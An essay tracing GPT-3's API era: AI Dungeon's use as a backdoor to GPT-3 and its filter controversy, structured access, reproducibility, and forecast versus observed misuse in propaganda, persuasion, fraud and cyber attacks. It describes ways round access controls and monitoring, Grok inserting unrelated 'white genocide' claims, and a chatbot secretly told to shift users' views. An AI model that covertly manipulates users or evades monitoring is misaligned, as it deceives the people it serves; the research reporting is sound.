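AI Dungeon is a text adventure made by Latitude, a small company in Utah. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude got early access to GPT-3, and Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that players paid $10 a month for Dragon, the version that used it.

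The game was nominally a narrow application, but players could write the opening scene and type anything as an action, including questions unrelated to the adventure. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the game gave players "general backdoor access to GPT-3". People still on OpenAI's waiting list could try the model by paying for a subscription.

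Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), revealed in August that GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom opening, to prevent backdoor access to GPT-3. This was a weak barrier because GPT-3 wrote every later reply. It also meant that some people who used the game to evaluate GPT-3 had been judging the older model. Later replies were also a poor test of GPT-3 because, according to Walton, Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, blocked certain tokens and kept only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story.

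A more serious problem emerged in early 2021, when some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children. Accounts differ on who found the stories. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), drawing on reporting by Wired, reports that a new OpenAI monitoring system found them and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it noticed such stories among players' published work and raised the matter with OpenAI itself. Latitude agreed with the ban that followed, but complained that OpenAI had made it choose between building a filter in very little time and adopting OpenAI's own, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

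Latitude introduced its own filter on 26 April without telling players. The filter made obvious mistakes. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes one story, about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, that was flagged after a swear word, and another in which a mother could not hug her children goodbye. The filter also missed some text it should have caught. Latitude's staff read flagged stories, and if a flag seemed correct they might read the player's other stories too. Many of the stories were intensely private. A security researcher who had found a way into the game's stored text estimated that about half the stories were unsuitable for work. Two players told Vice that they used the game therapeutically, one of them to deal with having been sexually abused as a child.

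The automatic system banned some players by mistake and others over text the model had written. Players found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude concluded that the original GPT-3 had learned from such material too. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text from its training data as aggressively as it might have.

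In May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the forum 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. According to Latitude, OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude also says it was slow to tell players, partly because OpenAI had to approve its announcements.

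In August Latitude stopped reading players' stories and agreed with OpenAI that when OpenAI's filter flagged a request, one of Latitude's own models would answer it, more slowly but under less restrictive rules. By then the game had lost much of its goodwill because of the filter, and Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reported that its app-store rating had fallen from 4.8 to 2.6. Latitude later moved to a different main provider, and it now promises never to moderate unpublished AI Dungeon stories.

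The episode is good evidence that an API gives its owner power over misuse. OpenAI could make a customer change its product within weeks, which would have been impossible if Latitude had held the weights. But to enforce its rules, OpenAI had to examine what people wrote in private, and a player who was wrongly banned could not appeal to OpenAI, whose policy had led to the ban. The August compromise also showed that OpenAI could not stop another model from answering the requests it kept away from GPT-3.

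### The case for structured access

Shevlane's "Structured Access" gives the fullest argument for arrangements like the GPT-3 API. A model is both a tool and information, which people can copy and alter once it is published. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it, which Shevlane calls structured access. This requires controls on use, such as filters and customer vetting. It also requires controls on modification and copying, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its filters.

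According to Shevlane, withholding only part of a model's information cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because users either know too little to run the model or know enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, for instance, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces text, because its replies were often offensive. Only people who found substitute code online could use the chatbot, and they had the whole system. Releasing smaller versions of GPT-2 first was similarly imprecise, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Through an API, by contrast, the developer can permit one use and forbid another, treat customers differently, and change the rules as it learns more.

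Shevlane expected such services to offer some of the advantages of published models. A developer could fine-tune its model for a customer after checking the request. Researchers who want to study a model's internals could send the developer a program to run on the model and receive the results. Universities and small companies that cannot afford to run an API could entrust their models to a central organisation, which would also set common standards for access.

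One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it, but gives nobody a say over what others do. Wide availability also does not necessarily help the weak. If everyone can buy handcuffs, the police still gain most because they have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employer can use AI to monitor employees, who cannot install it to monitor their boss.

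This argument is a good reply to the claim that publication automatically spreads power, but it doesn't justify letting a company set the rules. Shevlane agrees and proposes that governments or independent bodies set them instead. No such body oversaw GPT-3. OpenAI wrote the rules, decided who had broken them and profited from the customers it approved.

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, issued joint recommendations. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) advises developers to publish and enforce rules against misuse, for example with rate limits, filters and reviews before launch. It also advises them to ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics, test for bias and other weaknesses, and document the weaknesses that remain. It recommends that they consult widely, publish what they learn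 about misuse, and treat the workers who review outputs with respect. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued supportive statements.

These practices were sensible, and OpenAI was already following most of them. The text contains no means of enforcement, no right of appeal for customers, and no commitment to give independent researchers access or keep old models available. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, welcomed the text but said that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result, and called for more voices from universities and civil society.

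### Critics, prices and countries

A company that controls access can choose who examines its product. OpenAI ran an academic access programme from 2020, but at first admitted very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in their 2020 attack on GPT-3 that OpenAI had not given them research access despite repeated requests, and that a colleague who had access ran their tests for them. There is no proof that OpenAI kept them out because they were critics, and the long queue could also explain it. But outsiders had no way to check, which is a fault in the arrangement even if OpenAI had no such motive.

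The end of the waiting list largely answered this objection for researchers who only needed to send prompts, because they no longer had to explain their project to OpenAI first. By March 2022 OpenAI was also offering subsidised credits for work on topics "of particular interest to us", including bias and misuse, so it still chose which research to support. In 2024, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* still raised the question of how such programmes could avoid favouring already well-placed researchers, and recommended standard procedures for granting access across different AI systems.

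Price became less of an obstacle. In 2021 OpenAI charged 6 cents per thousand tokens for the largest GPT-3. At that price, a test with 2,000 questions, each with about 2,000 tokens of examples, cost about $240, and researchers usually had to run many such tests. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, at 0.2 cents per thousand tokens, at which the same test cost about $8.

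The country restrictions remained after the waiting list ended. A developer in an unsupported country could not get access by paying more or by describing a harmless project, and in 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from such places, including China. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) raises a related concern that, because large AI companies are concentrated in Western countries, their decisions about what a model may write, for example about sex, can impose one culture's values on users elsewhere.

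### Experiments that nobody can repeat

The most lasting objection to the API concerns reproducibility. To check an experiment, another researcher needs the same model. OpenAI announced at the launch that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology, which suits a product but makes experiments harder to repeat. It sold four sizes of GPT-3, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without disclosing how many parameters each had. The research group EleutherAI worked out the sizes in 2021 by comparing the models' test scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. In August of that year, Abramson and Emami (2021) were already calling work on such models "private science" in *Interpreting docstrings without using common sense*.

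In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts and described this as an undercount. After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep the model available to approved researchers for a limited time, but did not explain how it would choose them. At the time, it kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months. A researcher who got a different result from a newer model could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the model had changed.

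Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, show that the problem persists. They cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Companies now let customers select some dated versions, and OpenAI still offered three of GPT-4o, the oldest from May 2024. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping it available and assures them that it has not changed. OpenAI has retired the original GPT-3 models, so nobody outside the company can repeat earlier experiments on them.

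In one respect, researchers had better access in 2020 than they do now, because the original GPT-3 API returned text directly from the language model. Today's commercial systems may add hidden instructions, filters, web searches or a calculator, and outsiders often cannot tell which part produced an answer. If a system gets a sum right, for example, the language model may have worked it out itself or passed it to the calculator.

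Despite these problems, Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models adequate for showing that a system can do something at all, or for proposing solutions that researchers can check independently, such as a mathematical proof. Measuring a model's performance or comparing it with another requires a fixed version, and tracing how it computes its answers requires the weights and sometimes the training data. Developers could make some of this research possible by running researchers' tools on private models, as Shevlane proposes, but the GPT-3 API never offered such a service.

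## Since 2020: Misuse predicted from GPT-3 and misuse later observed

When OpenAI set its rules for GPT-3's customers in 2020, it had seen almost no cases of misuse and relied mostly on forecasts. Some of the earliest forecasts were in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues tested whether readers could recognise news stories written by the model, then asked who might want to misuse such a model and why nobody seemed to be doing so yet.

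### Telling GPT-3's articles from real ones

The researchers took the headlines and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site Newser and had each of their models write an article for each one. They put three real news articles in the prompt as examples, because without them GPT-3 often treated a headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it. The generated articles averaged about 200 words, close to the length of the originals. A program selected and formatted them, so nobody could pick the best ones.

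For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a series of headlines, each followed by either the real article or a generated one. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The team excluded "I don't know" answers when calculating accuracy. To check that participants were paying attention, it also showed them deliberately bad articles, generated by a small model with no examples in its prompt and extra randomness in its word choice.

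| Source of the generated articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. In a second test, with 12 Reuters stories and generated articles of about 500 words, readers again scored 52 per cent on GPT-3's articles, against 88 per cent on the bad ones. Readers did worst on an article about a split in the United Methodist Church, which only 12 per cent correctly identified.

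GPT-3 had no information about the events in the headlines, so a reader who checked the facts could have identified many of its articles as machine-written. Participants apparently judged them mainly by style. The test measured only whether people could recognise machine-written text, not whether they believed it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a later experiment by Spitale and colleagues that tested both. Its 697 participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. They were also slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 against 0.92 for false tweets by people.

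### Why OpenAI saw little immediate danger

Brown and colleagues listed six kinds of misuse: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and "pretexting", in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. Many of these had depended on people who could write well, and a good enough model would remove that limit.

OpenAI's staff had continued the forum monitoring they began with GPT-2. Since the spring of 2019 they had found fewer people experimenting with language models and no successful deployments. They could not monitor state-sponsored groups this way, so they consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in the operations most likely to benefit. The analysts doubted that language models were worth a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models wrote better propaganda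 than existing methods and because techniques for controlling their output were at an early stage.

Brown and colleagues thought unreliable output was the main obstacle to misuse. They gave the example of a social media bot that writes sensible posts 99 per cent of the time. If the bot writes 1,000 posts a day, about ten will be nonsense, and someone has to read all 1,000 to find them. The bot saves writing time but still needs a person, which limits how far the operation can grow. They expected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to be of more interest to malicious groups.

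A business that wants to answer customers' emails also needs a model that follows instructions and rarely writes nonsense. By improving its product, OpenAI would therefore remove the obstacle that it thought was holding back misuse.

### Outside tests of GPT-3

OpenAI gave some outside researchers access to GPT-3 to look for dangerous uses. Two of them, McGuffie and Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute, had also worked on the 2019 study of extremist text from GPT-2. Fine-tuning that model had taken them 10 to 12 hours, and its output still sounded like a manifesto whatever they asked for. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that GPT-3 needed only a short prompt. It could imitate forum discussions as well as manifestos, and could often write coherent extremist text in Russian from an English description.

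In the researchers' clearest result, GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers to factual questions about a conspiracy theory, but consistently endorsed the theory when the same questions came after three answers written from a believer's point of view. The model combined detailed knowledge of the movement with whatever attitude the prompt suggested. The researchers took their published samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid showing only the most alarming results.

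McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the model. They considered it likely that extremists would succeed in using a model without safeguards. Their samples support the claim that GPT-3 made extremist text easier to produce, but the researchers did not test its effect on readers. Recruitment may depend more on personal contact and a sense of belonging than on how much text is available.

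The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested a wider range of propaganda work. For CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, Ben Buchanan and colleagues divided disinformation into six tasks:

| Task | Result with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme | Excellent, with little human help |
| Expand a headline into a story with a given worldview | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
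| Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Invent material for a new conspiracy theory | Convincing in style, effect on followers unknown |
| Write messages aimed at particular groups to deepen divisions | Credible within minutes when a person helped, but with stereotypes and racist language |
| Change readers' opinions | Successful in a survey when people chose the messages |

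In the survey, people read five short messages about US policy that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. Among those who read messages against sanctions on China, the share opposed to sanctions was double what it would otherwise have been. The survey measured stated opinions and tested GPT-3 together with its human editors.

The CSET team mainly wanted to study that combination. It concluded that GPT-3 would not replace everyone in an operation but could help fewer people produce far more. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers thought no existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had interfered in the 2016 US election. They also pointed out that some of GPT-3's faults matter less in propaganda than elsewhere. Wandering off the subject or taking extreme positions would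 ruin a business report but may do little harm to an angry post.

CSET advised defenders to look for fake accounts and other means of spreading messages rather than try to identify who or what wrote them. This was sensible because readers could barely tell GPT-3's articles from human ones, and a network of fake accounts leaves evidence even when its posts are well written.

### What a machine-written post costs

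Participants at OpenAI's workshop with Stanford in October 2020 disagreed about whether GPT-3 would save propagandists money. Some thought people would remain cheaper, while others thought automation would cost much less than training and paying writers. Musser (2023) addressed the question quantitatively in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*.

Suppose a propagandist earns a wage of w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour. Each post costs w/L. With a language model, the same person generates drafts, reads them and rejects the bad ones. If this is α times as fast as writing, each draft costs w/(αL) in wages, plus c for computing. If only a share p of the drafts are usable, the cost of a usable post is:

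(w/(αL) + c) / p

Computing is so cheap that the result depends mainly on α and p. For example, if checking a draft is five times as fast as writing one, the model saves money as long as slightly more than one draft in five is usable.

Musser estimated the wages from press reports on Russian operations, which put them between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. The reports also suggested that workers wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Take a worker who earns $5.50 and writes 12.5 posts an hour, so that each post costs 44 cents, the same as Musser's average. If checking is five times as fast as writing and computing costs a cent per draft, each draft costs 8.8 + 1 = 9.8 cents. For a campaign of 10 million posts, which would cost $4.4 million by hand, the results are:

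| Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Cost of the campaign | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49.0 cents | $4.90 million | −$0.50 million |
| 25% | 39.2 cents | $3.92 million | $0.48 million |
| 50% | 19.6 cents | $1.96 million | $2.44 million |
| 75% | 13.1 cents | $1.31 million | $3.09 million |

The model pays for itself in this example once about 22 per cent of its drafts are usable. Across 10,000 random combinations of wages, speeds and computing costs, Musser found an average break-even point of about 25 per cent. Given CSET's results, GPT-3 could probably reach that rate for short posts. A model could therefore save money long before it was reliable enough to run without supervision, so the need for a human reader is less reassuring than Brown and colleagues thought.

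Musser used the same method to estimate how much protection an API provides. He assumed that a banned propagandist would need between half an hour and two hours to set up a new account, at an average cost of $6.84. In the example with 75 per cent usable drafts, a company that catches one draft in 1,000 adds less than a cent to the cost of each usable post. It would have to catch about one in 30 before hiring writers became cheaper. If the propagandist can download another model that is 90 per cent as good, however, monitoring can add at most 1.5 cents a post, or about $145,000 over the whole campaign, because the propagandist would switch models if it added more.

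Musser's estimates are rough. The figures for α came from studies of programmers using AI, because no one had measured how much time it saved propagandists. The calculation also leaves out the cost of creating believable accounts and finding an audience, which can exceed the cost of writing. Even the largest saving in the table, about $3 million, is small for a government. By Musser's count, at least ten states had each posted millions of fake tweets by the end of 2021 without that saving.

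### Propaganda from GPT-3

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of propaganda written by GPT-3 with that of real propaganda (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original and three propaganda articles on other subjects, and had it write three new articles on the original's topic.

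Each of 8,221 US adults read articles on two of the topics and said how much they agreed with the main claim of each. For the other four topics, they gave their opinion without reading anything, which provided a baseline.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
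| GPT-3's articles, from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3 was almost as persuasive as the professionals, and a little human work closed most of the gap. The last figure probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. The researchers chose the best articles by their survey scores, so some may have scored well by chance, and a propagandist would have to run a similar test first. The claims were also obscure. Many participants had probably never thought about who would pay for the wall, so an article about it may move them more than one on a familiar issue such as abortion. Goldstein and colleagues also gave participants the articles, whereas a real propagandist has to find readers.

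DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, is a case of misuse outside the laboratory. It helped spread invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023 the site filled its pages with articles copied almost word for word from other outlets. It then began using a language model to rewrite articles, and some of the model's notes were published by mistake. According to one note, OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article, but the exact version may have been different because language models often misidentify themselves.

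Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site's articles from before and after it began using AI. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period without it, and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators also used the model to score possible source articles for importance. In leaked instructions, they asked it to favour Republicans and take a cynical tone towards the US government.

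The case does not quite fit Musser's calculation, because copying an article had cost the site almost nothing. The model let the site rewrite almost any story with its own slant and in words that a search engine could not match to the original. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that other changes at the site had increased its output. They also thought the routine articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper, so that people would trust its few invented stories. The number of articles therefore indicates how much the operation produced, but not how many people it misled.

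### What the operators used the models for

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish regular reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports are the best public record of covert influence operations that use language models, but they are biased because each company sees only the people it catches on its own service and chooses which cases to publish.

OpenAI concluded in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, that AI-written content did not by itself determine whether an operation reached many people. Some posts attracted tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch attracted almost none. The popularity of the posting account appeared to matter more. This fits CSET's 2021 advice to focus on how messages spread.

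The report's largest case involved a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan for a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. These status reports described an operation to silence critics of the Chinese government that employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. The operation also ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. This is close to Musser's prediction that propagandists would turn to models they could download.

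A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August had built a fake research institute in Israel with a list of famous experts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the institute, but none of the articles on its website. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. Most posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

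The most successful operation OpenAI has reported used AI even less to write propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that this was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5 of a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. The group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. Some of the evidence for the operation's success comes from those reports, whose writers had a reason to exaggerate. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees,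 who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents.

An Iranian operation exposed at the same time was closer to what people had feared in 2020. Its operators invented journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names. The operators still had to get these journalists past real editors, so the text was only part of the deception.

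States and their contractors clearly use language models for propaganda, as Brown and colleagues had expected once the models improved. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which grew out of an October 2021 workshop, identified easy-to-use tools as a likely turning point because they would let propagandists use the technology without knowing machine learning. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was such a tool. But there is still no good evidence that large volumes of machine-written text have decided an election or drowned out public debate. There is also little record of extremists using language models to recruit on a large scale, the danger that McGuffie and Newhouse warned of. Extremist recruitment is not among the seven areas of harm covered in Anthropic's latest misuse report, though the report would not include a group that ran its own model.

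### Persuasion by conversation

In 2020, fears of misuse were mostly about text that people would read. Chatbots could also argue with each person individually and answer their objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 19,000 typed conversations to compare leading models with people who persuade competitively or professionally.

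Participants in Britain rated how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A conversation with a randomly chosen member of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat, although they had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare. AI models raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

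The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap to about 4 points. Limiting the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, closed the gap. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups tested, the number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The participants were bad at noticing when the other side had made things up.

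In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The fundraisers had to type, which is not how they usually work, so the result does not show that AI would outperform them when fundraising door to door.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's original effect of 12.9 points in this group had fallen to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

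These experiments measure how persuasive a model is once someone has agreed to talk to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers had a real example of the danger from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. Those claims were easy to notice, but a company could try to influence its users more subtly.

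The team built its own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters who had already used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

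| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The change of one percentage point was too small to distinguish from zero. The main reason seems to have been that basic income often didn't come up. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had had a conversation that touched on it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had chosen an issue that connects easily with everyday talk about work and money.

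The hidden persuasion had a smaller effect partly because only 60 per cent of people encountered it, but also because a few passing remarks are much weaker than a sustained argument. If it affected only the people who encountered it, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. Their study is good evidence about subtle persuasion on one issue over two months. It is less informative about chatbots that people consult about how to vote, because those users would start the political conversation themselves. A company could also try to influence many opinions at once, and a one-point shift, if real, could matter in a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues measured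 large effects of AI models on a willing audience, which a political campaign would still have to find.

### Fraud

A scammer doesn't need as large an audience as a propagandist, because one victim can be worth thousands of dollars. The unreliability that Brown and colleagues saw as an obstacle also matters less to a scammer, who can try other targets if an incoherent message loses one.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a scam that divided the work between people and software. A group probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media, with text written by ChatGPT. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent men on to the messaging service Telegram, where human workers and automated replies kept the conversation going. A supposed mentor then pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks", and finally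 invented a large fee. The group also used ChatGPT to translate between its Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write reports on how much money each victim might still have. The swindlers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Another group in the same report posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. It most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes into American English or the style of a lawyer. Awkward language had long been a warning sign of fraud, and cheap, fluent translation removes it. This also helps with phishing. Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft English emails to US state officials and policy analysts from a supposed consulting company in Hong Kong.

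The total harm is difficult to measure. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) cites the FBI's figure of about $20.9 billion in reported US losses to online crime in 2025. *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) puts losses to AI-related fraud at close to $1 billion, and *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026) attributes most of that sum to fake investments. If the figures cover the same period, AI was involved in less than 5 per cent of the reported losses.

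That share could be too low, because victims often cannot tell that software wrote the messages. It could also overstate the effect of language models, because "AI-related" fraud includes cloned voices and faked videos, and some victims would have lost money to an ordinary swindler anyway. Most fraud also goes unreported. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion for reported scams but cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. With totals this uncertain, researchers cannot calculate how much language models have added. Individual cases do establish that criminals routinely use the models and have taken money from people with their help.

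### Essays, office work and computer intrusion

Brown and colleagues listed fraudulent academic essays as a potential misuse but did not discuss them further. This misuse was among the fastest to spread. Students began handing in ChatGPT's work soon after its release, and in January 2023 New York City's public schools blocked the site on their networks. None of the obstacles in OpenAI's threat analysis applied, because a student needs only one essay, has to read it only once, and already has a reader for it. The harm is hard to measure because it depends on what the student would otherwise have learned.

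Spam was also among the predicted misuses, and AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Much of that text is not misuse, and most people who post it don't intend to deceive anyone. But the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to produce batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram posted as if they came from people in different parts of the world.

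The forecasts also paid little attention to routine office work. Researchers in 2020 and 2021 tested GPT-3's ability to write propaganda, but the operators caught in 2026 also used ChatGPT to translate, summarise and report to their managers. Such work helps an organisation run more smoothly but does not appear in anything it publishes, so a detector for machine-written posts would miss it, although the company that runs the model can see it.

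The largest omission from Brown and colleagues' list of likely misuses was breaking into computers. They mentioned malicious software only in passing, as something that phishing emails deliver and as a topic on the forums they monitored. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, cyber operations come first and fill about 37 pages, compared with four for fraud. The company chose its cases for being notable or new, so these proportions do not show how common each kind of misuse is. The attackers included criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups, and Anthropic describes a change in the model's role from assistant to orchestrator. It thinks the main danger is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack and lets a small group attack more targets, which it considers more serious than a model's ability to find new software flaws in bulk.

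The analysts of 2020 had some excuse, because GPT-3 wrote code poorly and could not operate a computer by itself. They also thought of its output mainly as text for people to read, so they asked whether readers would notice or believe it. But an attacker can test a program by running it, and if it fails, a model can read the error message and try again without a person checking every draft.

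## 2021: Many builders, a name for the category, and objections to size

For almost a year after May 2020, OpenAI was the only organisation known to have a dense language model of GPT-3's size. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Between April 2021 and April 2022, developers in five countries announced nine more such models. People began to use "large language models" as the name for the category, and a group of researchers, several of them at Google, asked whether anyone should be building models this large.

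### The other models

| Model | Announced | Months after GPT-3 | Developer | Country | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 11 | Huawei and partners | China | 200 billion | Weights of smaller versions only |
| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 12 | Naver | South Korea | 204 billion | Naver's own services, later selected customers |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | 12 | Google | US | 137 billion | None at first |
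| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | 15 | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 billion | API, open to anyone who signed up |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 17 | Inspur | China | 245 billion | API, by application |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 17 | Microsoft and Nvidia | US | 530 billion | None at first |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 19 | DeepMind | UK | 280 billion | None |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 19 | Baidu and a partner | China | 260 billion | Weights kept private |
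| PaLM | April 2022 | 23 | Google | US | 540 billion | None at first |

Google did not disclose LaMDA's size until January 2022, and Naver's research paper described a version of HyperCLOVA with only 82 billion parameters. The table leaves out mixture-of-experts models because their parameter counts are misleading. Google's Switch Transformer, for example, had 1.5 trillion parameters but used only about 0.1 per cent of them for each token. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) estimated that training Switch Transformer took about a quarter as much computation as training GPT-3.

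Participants at the October 2020 workshop guessed that a developer might have six to nine months before others reproduced its results. By February 2021, nine months after GPT-3's publication, nobody had announced a comparable model. PanGu-α came two months later but was a poor match, since Huawei had trained it on Chinese text and on far fewer tokens. The closest substitute was AI21's Jurassic-1, an English model of almost the same size that outsiders could pay to use. It came out 15 months after GPT-3's publication. AI21 let anyone sign up, while OpenAI still had a waiting list, which it dropped three months later.

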